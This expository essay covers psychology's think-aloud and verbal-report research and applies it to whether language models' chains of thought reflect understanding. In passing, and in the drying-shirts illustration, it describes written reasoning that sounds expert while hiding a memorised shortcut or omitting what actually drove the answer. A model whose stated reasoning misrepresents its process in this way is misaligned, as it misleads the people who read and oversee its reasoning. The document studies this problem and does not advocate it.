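# Think-aloud methods for judging whether a language model's written reasoning reflects understanding

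## Thinking aloud, chains of thought and the two questions

Thinking aloud means saying whatever one is attending to while doing a task, without explaining or justifying it. Psychologists use it to study reasoning. They ask a person to keep talking while working on a problem, then study the transcript, which they call a protocol. Reports given during the task are called concurrent, and those given afterwards are called retrospective. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give a sample of what people say when they multiply 24 by 36 in their heads: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty."

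Working through 24 × 36 aloud makes a very poor explanation but rather good evidence of how the speaker got the answer. One person says that 6 times 4 is 24 and carries the 2, then that 6 times 2, plus the 2, is 14, which gives 24 × 6 = 144. Adding 24 × 30 = 720 gives 864. Another person might take 25 × 36 = 900 and subtract 36. Both get 864, so only the talk shows which method each used.

Language models now produce text that looks a lot like a think-aloud protocol. Before giving its final answer, a model may write out lines or pages of working, called its chain of thought, and readers naturally take this as a record of how it reached the answer. If they are right, a century of experience with human verbal reports, much of it about how such reports go wrong, could help them judge whether a model has understood a problem.

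### A short history of the method

Thinking aloud grew out of classical introspection, a method that psychologists came to distrust. Trained observers watched the events in their own consciousness and described them, an approach Edward Titchener championed at Cornell. The practical flaw, according to Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) in *The Think Aloud Method*, was that the inner events themselves counted as the data and only one person had access to them, so nobody could replicate a study or settle a dispute. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* describes one such dispute, over "imageless thought", at the start of the twentieth century. Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg reported mental contents that were not images of any kind, and both Titchener and Wilhelm Wundt, in Leipzig, rejected the claim.

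Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, declared that introspection "forms no essential part" of psychology's methods. Behaviourism, the movement he launched, confined the science to what an outsider can observe. Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, still thought that thinking aloud would teach psychologists more than introspection could. He described trying it on a house guest who had come across a curved nickel pan on a stand near the shower. The guest considered an invalid's table, then a failed invention, then something for washing or weighing a baby. On the third morning he realised that the curve would fit a person's neck and that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser. Watson compared the false starts to those of a rat in a maze. Because the guest spoke them aloud, anyone in the room could have written them down.

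In *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, Costall (2006) argues that introspectionism never dominated psychology and that psychologists never stopped using introspection. He calls it largely a myth that these events were the clean overthrow textbooks often describe. The damage was mainly to introspection's reputation, and thinking aloud suffered by association.

A few researchers carried on. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot had chess masters talk while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the major advance. They wanted to explain how a person solves a problem by writing a computer program that went through the same steps. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes their procedure. The researcher uses the protocol to work out how the person understood the problem and which moves they considered. The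 researcher then traces the path the person took, infers the rules they used to choose each move, and runs those rules as a program to see whether it follows the same path. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) added a theory of which reports deserve trust. They proposed treating what people say as data to be explained, like response times or eye movements, without assuming that it is accurate.

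Analysing think-aloud protocols was extremely slow. Ohlsson estimates that one person's attempt at one problem could take 10 to 30 hours to analyse, and Newell and Simon's account of a single 20-minute protocol, on a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, fills 95 pages. Ohlsson gives more weight to the difficulty of combining results. People solve the same problem in qualitatively different ways, and psychologists had no equivalent of an average for strategies, so a long analysis showed only how one person had solved one problem. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol analysis as a task for artificial intelligence*, had already tried to automate the analysis with a program, PAS-I, but the software of the time was too weak. The full procedure dropped out of use from the early 1990s, though thinking aloud survived in education research and in the testing of computer interfaces.

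Language models have since removed most of the labour. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the moves the player had tried. Human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials, so they would have needed about 816 hours for all 4,947 usable trials. The model finished in under two hours, for $74. Every model the team tested agreed with the human coders somewhat less than the coders agreed with each other. Still, graphs in a common format partly address Ohlsson's complaint, at least for one simple game. Using them, the team found, for instance, that 47% of the players who failed a problem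 that required division had never tried dividing. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, with 44,038 transcripts of people choosing between risky options.

### How a model writes its chain of thought

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If $q$ is the question, the token at position $t$ comes from the distribution

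$$p(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the chain of thought is simply the run of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ before the final answer begins.

Anyone who reads the chain as a protocol is reading part of the working itself, because once "24 × 6 = 144" is in the text, every later step can draw on it, much as a person draws on figures jotted on paper. But much of the computation never appears in the text. To produce a single token, the network passes numbers called activations through many successive layers, and the reader sees only the resulting token. So the model may have needed the written steps to reach its answer, or it may have been able to reach the same answer without them. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, note from earlier experiments that how much the answer depends on the stated steps varies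 with the task and the size of the model.

In 2022 researchers elicited chains of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to reason step by step. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write long chains without being told. Like other language models, they first learn to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human writing. They then undergo reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks with automated tests. The program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the token choices in high-scoring attempts become more probable.

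In the basic version of this training, the score depends on the final answer, so text that tends to lead to right answers becomes more likely whether or not it describes what the network did. And because the model first learned from human writing, including textbook solutions, it can write like an expert without working through the problem as an expert would.

The results do not sound much like Ericsson and Simon's fragments. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares real learners' utterances with a model's imitations of them, and its subtitle describes the imitations as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". The chain also differs in a practical way, since it may be an inner monologue that the user never sees, as *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out.

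### What it means to represent a problem

Consider two household questions.

- Three shirts take 30 minutes to dry in the sun. How long do six shirts take?
- Three shirts take 30 minutes to iron. How long do six shirts take?

The two questions use the same numbers and nearly all the same words, but their answers differ. Six shirts still dry in 30 minutes if the line has room, because they all dry at the same time. Ironing six takes 60 minutes for one person with one iron, who has to iron them one at a time.

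The shirts, the numbers and the phrasing are surface features, meaning objects, words or layout that do not determine how to solve the problem. Whether the shirts are handled one at a time or all together is the deep structure, the set of relations that does determine how to solve it. The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues popularized this distinction by asking physics novices and experts to sort problems into groups.

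A problem representation is the solver's own version of the problem: what they start from, what they have to find and which principles they think apply. Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving*, similarly distinguished the task as an experimenter would define it from the "problem space", the task as the solver defines it in order to solve it. Two people can read the same sentence about shirts and work in different problem spaces, one picturing a row of shirts in the sun and the other seeing a sum with the numbers 3, 6 and 30.

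### Two questions, four cases

Asking whether a chain of thought reflects understanding raises two questions. The first is whether the text accurately reports the process that produced the answer. AI researchers call this faithfulness and treat it as a matter of degree. The second is whether that process uses the deep structure of the problem, which would be a question even if the model wrote nothing.

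A sentence in a model's written reasoning can be true of the world but false as a report of how the model reached its answer. "Shirts on a line dry simultaneously" is correct physics, but it describes the model's reasoning only if the model used that fact to reach the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction for human reports, between the accuracy of the information someone gives and the accuracy of an explanation based on it.

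The two questions can come apart in either direction. Suppose several solvers, people or models, meet the drying problem.

- One writes, "They all dry at once, so still 30 minutes," and did reach the answer by working out that the shirts dry together. The report is true and the reasoning is deep.
- One writes, "Twice the shirts, so twice the time: 60 minutes," and did nothing except double the number. This is a true report of shallow reasoning.
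- One writes, "Evaporation proceeds independently on each garment, so total drying time does not depend on their number: 30 minutes." It reads like a physicist's work. In fact the solver has seen this riddle many times, and the words "shirts", "dry" and "sun" were enough to bring up the stock answer. The report is false and covers a shortcut.
- One writes, "Just a guess: 30 minutes," although the answer did depend on a representation of the shirts as drying side by side. The reasoning is deep and the report is false.

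The third solver is the most likely to mislead a reader, because both its text and its answer look right. The second solver is wrong but easy to correct, because its mistake is visible in the text. Real chains of thought are less clear-cut than these four cases. A long chain may report most of its steps accurately but omit the hint that determined the answer, and a solver may understand only part of a structure.

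The two questions also call for different evidence. If we add to the drying problem that the line holds only three shirts, the answer becomes 60 minutes, for two batches, though the wording has hardly changed. The solver who remembered the riddle will probably say 30 again, while the solvers who represented the shirts as drying together should adjust. This helps answer the second question but does little for the first, because the solver who claimed to be guessing would adjust too. To learn whether a text is a true report, a researcher has to find out whether the answer depended on the reasons given in the text. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat a model's written steps as a claim to check against outside criteria.

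A correct answer settles neither question. The solver who doubles without thinking gets the ironing problem right. Simon and Newell illustrated the general point with a conjuring trick, in which a spectator can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without knowing how it got there. Van Someren and colleagues give a classroom example in which students must find the final pressure of a gas that starts at 120 kilopascals and expands from 2 litres to 3 at constant temperature. Novices tend to look for a formula containing pressure and work backwards, while experts tend to reason forwards from the situation. Both can reach 80 kilopascals, and neither the answer nor the student's notes show which method the student used or whether the student checked that the formula applied.

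Models can also reach a right answer without using the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 that showed this in neural networks of the type behind language models. On five mathematical tasks, the networks relied mainly on matching new problems to similar cases from training, and only secondarily on a general rule, even when they wrote out their steps. Those networks are older than today's reasoning models, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often this happens now.

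People's choices also leave doubt about how they were made. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model propose mathematical accounts of how each of 72 people chose between gambles, once from the choices alone and once with their think-aloud transcripts added. For 69.4% of participants, the two searches produced best accounts from different families of mechanism. Some of that difference may be noise, since the paper doesn't report how often two searches on the choices alone would disagree. But adding the transcripts also improved predictions of held-back choices on average, with a better fit for 59.7% of participants. The transcripts therefore seem to have carried information that the choices lacked.

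The same caution applies to wrong answers. A student who writes 800 kilopascals for the gas problem has probably misplaced a decimal point, and may still have understood the physics.

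## How people produce verbal reports and when the reports can be trusted

To use a protocol as evidence about someone's thinking, a researcher needs some idea of how the person came to say those words. Ericsson and Simon compared this to a physicist using a pan balance, who needs at least a rough theory of how the balance works. Their 1980 article gives a theory of where the speech comes from.

In this theory, a remark is data that a model of the speaker must account for, so using the theory doesn't require taking the speaker's word. Suppose someone solves a puzzle and afterwards says that they used subgoals, or intermediate aims. Many models of that person would give the same report without any memory of solving the puzzle. The person might just assume, for example, that sensible people use subgoals. But suppose they immediately name a particular subgoal that suits the puzzle and fits the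 moves they made. This report deserves belief because it is much harder to build a model that would produce that subgoal unless it was stored in the person's memory.

Experimenters already reason this way about final answers. They ask people to state the solution to a problem, rather than just raise a hand when they have solved it, however trustworthy the people seem. Stating the solution is good evidence that the person found it, since it is hard to see how else they could state it.

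### What a person has available to report

Ericsson and Simon kept their model of memory simple so that most psychologists of the time could accept it. Long-term memory holds a vast amount, but storing something new there takes about 8 to 10 seconds. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to or has just attended to, which Ericsson and Simon call heeded information. It has room for only a few familiar items (they suggest four, with a question mark), and new items push out old ones. People can speak directly only from short-term memory, so anything in long-term memory has to return there before they can say it. If information never entered short-term memory, they cannot recall it later.

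Their example is multiplying 17 by 45 mentally. The table shows the items they listed next to the arithmetic of the usual school method.

| What the person does | What they could report |
|---|---|
| Starts with 45 times the 7 of 17 | 45, 17, 7, "times" |
| Works out 7 × 5 = 35 and carries the 3 | 3 |
| Works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 3, giving 31 tens | 315 |
| Turns to the 1 of 17, which stands for 10 | 45, 1, "times" |
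| Adds 450 to 315 | "plus", 765 |

Ericsson and Simon offered the list as an illustration and did not insist on its details. Some people would probably also notice the 35 or the 450. Someone who calculates 17 × 50 = 850 and subtracts 17 × 5 = 85 would reach 765 without producing 315, so hearing "315" helps a researcher tell which method a person used.

A person adding 3 and 4 can report much less. The 3, the 4, the "plus" and the 7 may all pass through short-term memory, so the person can report them, but not how they got the 7. An adult retrieves it from long-term memory in one step, with no intermediate product, so "I just knew it" is a complete report. Recognising a face or a word is similar. It may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and people become aware of the face or word without becoming aware of the features they used to recognise it. Ericsson and Simon expected short-term memory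 to register steps lasting a second or two, but no shorter ones.

As people practise a task, more of it falls below that threshold. Ericsson and Simon compared a practised skill to a compiled computer program. A computer can interpret a program line by line, which lets an onlooker inspect the result of each line, or it can first compile the program into a form that runs roughly ten times as fast but no longer exposes those results. They review a 1966 experiment in which Dean and Martin had people learn linked lists of paired items. People who had learned to pair A with B, and B with C, then learned to pair A with C. Most reported using at least one of the linking B items. Those who then practised the final list for ten extra rounds reported significantly fewer.

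The person who knows a task best may have the least to say about it. A novice at arithmetic who still carries digits can describe each one, while an expert may see the answer at once and have little to describe. A short protocol could come from someone who understands the problem deeply or from someone who matched its wording to an old answer, and a reader can't tell which from the length alone.

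People also leave out things they attended to. They tend to fall silent when a task becomes hard, including while they are reorganising their representation of the problem, which is when their reports would be most useful to a researcher. If a step leads immediately to a demanding one, they may also lose the intermediate result from short-term memory before they can mention it.

### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

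Once information is in short-term memory, the speaker still has to turn it into speech. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work this takes.

At Level 1 the information is already in words or numbers, and the person only has to say it aloud. Most of the items in the 17 × 45 example are already in this form. At Level 2 the person is attending to something in another form, such as a mental picture of a puzzle piece in a new position, and has to find words for it. The translation takes time and may be incomplete, but it adds nothing to what the person was attending to.

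Level 3 covers instructions that make people select from their thoughts or add to them. A driver who must call out every traffic hazard has to check whether each thing they notice is a hazard. A puzzle solver who must give a reason for every move may have to invent one, since people often make a move without thinking of a reason. In both cases, the instruction gives the person an extra task, which partly shapes what they say.

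The theory implies that Level 1 speech should leave the thinking unchanged, Level 2 speech should at most slow it down, and Level 3 speech may change its course. Experiments on whether talking alters performance test these predictions directly. Level 3 reports are also less accurate, because a person asked to explain what they are doing, rather than to say what they are thinking, can answer by reasoning about their own behaviour as an onlooker would.

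### When and how the researcher asks

A concurrent report draws on information while it is still in short-term memory. A retrospective report can be nearly as good if the task was short and the person is asked immediately, because some of the information is still in short-term memory and helps them retrieve the rest. Reports get worse with delay. They also get worse when the task is repetitive, since someone who has just sorted a hundred similar cards may describe the wrong one without realizing it.

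Researchers often make verbal reports harder to trust by waiting until the end of a session to ask a question like "How did you do these tasks?" Ericsson and Simon list several ways a person might arrive at an answer. They might remember a procedure they knowingly followed throughout, recall a few trials and generalise from them, or redo a few in their head and watch what happens. They might also draw on general knowledge of how such tasks ought to be done, which could produce a fluent, sensible answer unrelated to anything they did. The person may not know which of these they are doing. John Flanagan's critical incident technique, an interview method from applied psychology, avoids the problem by asking about single events. His interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to think of one occasion when they had felt acute disorientation or vertigo, and to describe what they had seen, heard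 or felt that brought it on.

The form of the question also affects how strongly an answer counts as evidence. Suppose a researcher suspects that people use X as a subgoal. One person answers "yes" to the question "Did you use X as a subgoal?" Another, asked whether they used any subgoals and which, says they used X. A third, without being asked about subgoals, remarks while working, "I was first trying to get X." All three have in effect reported using X, but Ericsson and Simon rank the spontaneous remark as the strongest evidence and the bare "yes" as the weakest.

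A little probability shows why. What matters is how much likelier the report is from someone who used X than from someone who did not:

$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{used } X)}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{did not use } X)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who used X would say "yes" when asked whether they had, but so would 60% of those who hadn't, because X sounds reasonable and the experimenter seems to expect it. A "yes" is then only 1.5 times as likely from someone who used X as from someone who didn't. If half of those who used X would mention it unprompted, but only 2% of the others would, an unprompted mention is 25 times as likely from someone who used it. An open question about subgoals falls somewhere in between, because it doesn't mention X but does indicate what kind of thing the researcher wants to hear about. A pointed question can also spoil later trials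 by showing people which aspect of the task is important.

### The case against

Ericsson and Simon were writing partly in answer to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people asked why they did something look for a plausible cause and report that. They may feel they are looking inward, but they are applying the same everyday theories of behaviour they would use to explain a stranger's actions.

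Nisbett and Wilson tested the idea with small studies of ordinary judgements. In one, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered.

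In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had chosen to steer a later answer. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of students giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave a word pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

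People also credited causes that seemed to have no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

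The most ambitious experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared people's accounts of their own judgements with guesses by outsiders. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, said she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file read a one-line description of each factor and guessed how it would influence their own ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

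| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that a superb academic record counts, and wrong about almost everything else. The outsiders were just as accurate as the readers, both on intelligence and on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theories. They proposed counting a correct report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

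Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the limits of these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, though their own predictions turned out to be about as poor as their subjects'. Some people may have denied an influence, such as the position of the stockings, to avoid looking silly. The researchers also hadn't interrupted a process as it happened or told people to watch their own thinking, so the studies could not show that accurate reports were impossible.

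### What the replies settle

Ericsson and Simon answered that the experimenters had mostly asked people for information they had never paid attention to. A shopper inspecting stockings attends to the fabric and has no reason to think "this one is on the right", so searching her memory would not turn up the position even if it had swayed her. Some of the questions also called for guesses more than memories. In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took far stronger electric shocks if they had first swallowed a dummy pill and been told it would cause palpitations and trembling. Afterwards the experimenter remarked that they had taken more shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?", a wording that invites a guess. One typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks.

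Ericsson and Simon also objected that the questions came too late, after the relevant information had left short-term memory. This part of their reply is less convincing because, by Nisbett and Wilson's account, the questions in almost all of the research came immediately after the judgement, often within seconds, and the shoppers explained their choice as soon as they had announced it.

The dispute over an experiment by Norman Maier (1931) shows how much can depend on the details of a report. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord in motion as he walked about the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent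 questioning. Ericsson and Simon pointed out, as other writers usually had not, that everyone who described the solution as coming in more than one step reported the hint. Those who did not report it were among the people to whom the idea had come all at once, as the theory would expect if they recognised the solution without intermediate thoughts. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the useful one had helped. This result looks more like fabrication than omission, and Ericsson and Simon's article does not discuss it.

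Another objection is that these experiments can't show whether any one person's explanation was wrong. In the word-pair study, the cues doubled the rate of target answers from 10% to 20%. Of every 100 students who had learned a cue, about 20 gave the target answer, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. The experiment can't identify those 10. The student who said that her mother used Tide may have been one of them, and her explanation may have been true. Ericsson and Simon argue that people in one condition can't remember why they behaved differently from people in another, because they never made that comparison. Still, if the cues accounted for roughly half of the target answers and almost nobody mentioned them, many students must have left out something that influenced them.

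Smith and Miller objected more broadly in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a form that no result could refute, and had defined causes in a way that ruled out access to them from the start. They also criticised several of the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the job-applicant data they found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own processes. Each correlation in the table compares averages for just five factors, so a figure such as 0.11 is very imprecise. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) attributes Nisbett and Wilson's results to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter expects of them. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that these might explain some of their results, such as those for the *Rabbit, Run* passages.

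Despite their dispute, the two sides agreed on a lot. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon noted that their own theory says people can report these same things. Nisbett and Wilson warned that people mistake such products of thinking for the process itself. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, said that the idea of the swinging cord had come to him together with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that the image may have helped him but was not how he solved the problem. Still, these products are much of what a researcher needs to study how people represent problems. A researcher who hears someone say "315" can tell which method the person was using, though not how memory supplied 7 × 5.

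### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, described Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, and pointed out that no programme of experiments had built on it. They had already found a way to show that individuals, not just groups, were giving reasons that could not be true.

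In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a conjuror's trick, with a second card hidden behind the first, to hand them the face they had rejected.

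Johansson and colleagues had 354 switched trials after excluding two participants because the experimenter had made mistakes during the switch. People noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time. Including those they identified in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They missed switches about as often when the faces were quite dissimilar as when they were similar. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch.

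Participants also explained choices they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, one who had chosen a blonde woman said it was "because she had dark hair". Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn. Three raters who did not know which trials were switched found the explanations equally emotional, specific and certain in switched and ordinary trials. The explanations were also similar in length. Almost the only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a switch, though in just 5% of those reports.

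The objection about groups and individuals does not apply here, because the experimenter knows which face the person pointed to on every trial. Someone who cites the dark hair of a woman they rejected is wrong about their own choice. Inattention does not easily explain the effect either. In an earlier computer version that used men's faces, eye-tracking confirmed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet they still missed most of the switches. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that later studies found the effect even after accounting for attention, engagement and social pressure.

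It is less clear how much this should lower confidence in ordinary reports. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people routinely make up their reasons, and that truthful reporting is what needs special argument. Their results are compatible with this, but the participants were answering a "why" question after choosing, with a misleading photograph in front of them. Ericsson and Simon would count that as Level 3, and would expect people to build an answer from whatever information was available. The experiment did not record what the same people would have said aloud while comparing the two faces. Some explanations also fitted the original face, which shows that some people still remembered their first choice after the switch. The experiment does rule out judging a report by its confidence or detail, since neither was greater in reports about real choices than in reports about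 choices that never happened.

### When a human report is informative

Reports are much more reliable when people speak during a task about information they need for it. Ericsson and Simon found only one study claiming that concurrent reports contradict behaviour. In it, William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted 71.8% of cards correctly but stated a correct or related rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could report.

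Donelson Dulany and Daniel O'Connell (1963) showed that guessing could explain the gap. With two piles, someone who does not know the answer will be right half the time. If $k$ is the share of trials on which people knew the answer, the share they sort correctly is

$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.718,$$

which gives $k = 0.436$, close to the 48.4% of trials on which they stated a suitable rule. When Dulany and O'Connell checked each stated rule against the sorting that followed, people had put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

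A report that matches a person's behavior may still not give the true cause of that behavior. A person who has just announced a rule, for example, may follow it because they announced it. A consistent report can also be incomplete. In a concept-learning study by Wilson in the 1970s, people sorted examples and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, they and strangers sorted the examples again using those written rules. People's second sortings agreed better with the strangers' sortings than with their own first ones. All the sortings were broadly alike, but people had evidently known something the first time that they had not written down.

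A researcher who wants trustworthy reports should therefore ask for them during the task, or immediately after a short one, and should ask what went through the person's mind rather than why they acted. The question should be about something the person had to hold in mind for a second or so. People asked about recognition, well-practised steps or the influence of a room's layout will say nothing or guess. The question should not contain the answer, and the reply should be specific enough to check against the person's moves, errors or timing. If the researcher has to ask about causes, comparing the reply with an outsider's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson did, is a good safeguard, but an experiment that changes the supposed cause is better.

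Even when a report meets all of these conditions, the absence of a thought from it is only weak evidence that the person didn't have that thought. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, observed that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". For example, someone who mutters "315" while multiplying 17 by 45 has very probably multiplied 45 by 7, since few other methods produce that number, but another person may do the same step silently.

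## Whether putting thoughts into words changes the thinking

Having to report their thoughts can change how people think, an effect psychologists call reactivity. An accurate think-aloud protocol can therefore still mislead a researcher about how the person would have thought in silence. To test for reactivity, psychologists give the same problems to people who think aloud and to a control group who work silently, then compare the groups' accuracy and speed.

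The test can miss a change, because talking might lead people to swap one method for another that works equally well. A difference in accuracy is stronger evidence than the lack of one, and suggests that the protocols record a kind of thinking that people wouldn't have done if they hadn't been asked to talk.

### Four tasks, aloud and in silence

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran this test on four tasks for which Ericsson and Simon's theory made different predictions. Students unscrambled five-letter anagrams such as GORRI (rigor). They added three three-digit numbers in their heads, one column at a time. They completed Raven's matrices, which are grids of figures with one figure missing. They also chose the better of two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. (Multiplying gives average payoffs of about $2.21 and $2.32,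 so the second is slightly better.)

Each of the 24 students did all four tasks: one in silence, one thinking aloud, and two with a report afterwards. So on each task, six students worked silently and six others thought aloud, with 45 test problems each.

The theory implied that talking might slow people down on anagrams and gambles but shouldn't affect their accuracy, because they already hold letters and numbers in a form they can say. The prediction was less certain for addition, which fills short-term memory with running totals, and for the matrices, where people have to find words for shapes.

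| Task | Expected effect of talking | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Slower at most | No reliable change | +44% |
| Gambles | Slower at most | +0.20 | +22% |
| Mental addition | Possible disruption | −0.14 | +7% |
| Raven's matrices | Possible disruption | No reliable change | +7% |

(Only the delays on anagrams and gambles were statistically reliable.)

The theory was right about the anagrams and the risk with addition, but wrong about the gambles. Russo and colleagues also counted the matrices against it, which seems a little harsh because the 1980 version predicted at most a delay on that task.

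People may have chosen gambles better when talking because, with an experimenter listening, they did the sums properly. Multiplying two-digit figures mentally is tedious, and someone working silently can take shortcuts. Russo and colleagues offered this explanation only as speculation, but it fits the longer times of those who talked. It also fits their finding that people who solved problems silently, knowing they would have to report afterwards, mostly changed in the same direction as those who talked. Expecting to give a report may therefore matter as well as speaking.

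Each figure comes from only six people, so the exact sizes of these effects are not very reliable. Russo and colleagues sensibly concluded that studies should include a silent group, because researchers can't yet be sure from the theory that talking is harmless on a new task.

### What the combined experiments show

In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. On an IQ scale, that corresponds to a difference of about one point. People took longer when they thought aloud. When experimenters asked people to describe or explain their thinking, however, performance improved, which is consistent with the theory's distinction between saying one's thoughts and explaining them. This improvement is a problem for researchers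 because it means that explaining changed how people solved the problems.

An average near zero doesn't overturn the 1989 experiment, because it could mean that talking never matters or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Russo and colleagues also found no significant change when they averaged across their four tasks. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a study in which older adults gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices by thinking aloud, though nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The experimenters suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this.

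Describing a memory that is hard to put into words can also impair it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who described a bank robber they had seen on video were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup than people who had listed US states and capitals. When many laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* (2014), those who described the robber immediately after the video were 4% less likely to choose him, and those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. The effect seems real, but smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing.

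### A model's text is also its memory

Someone who stops talking in the middle of a sum can carry on silently, because the figures are still in short-term memory. A language model has no equivalent lasting memory outside the text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word, so anything they will need later has to go on the board.

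The network likewise starts each step from only the text so far. The software stores some activations from earlier positions to save time, but this adds no information, since running the network on the same text would produce them again.

The memory wipe in the analogy is slightly too strict, because work that the network did silently at an earlier word can still help at later ones. Each layer of the network reads the activations in the layer below, at the current position and at every earlier one:

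$$h_t^{(\ell)} = f_\ell\!\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at position $t$ in layer $\ell$. A hidden result can only be used at least one layer above where it was computed. After the last layer, the model can continue only by choosing a token and starting again from the first layer. So it can do a short calculation such as 6 × 4 without writing anything, but not an indefinitely long series of dependent steps.

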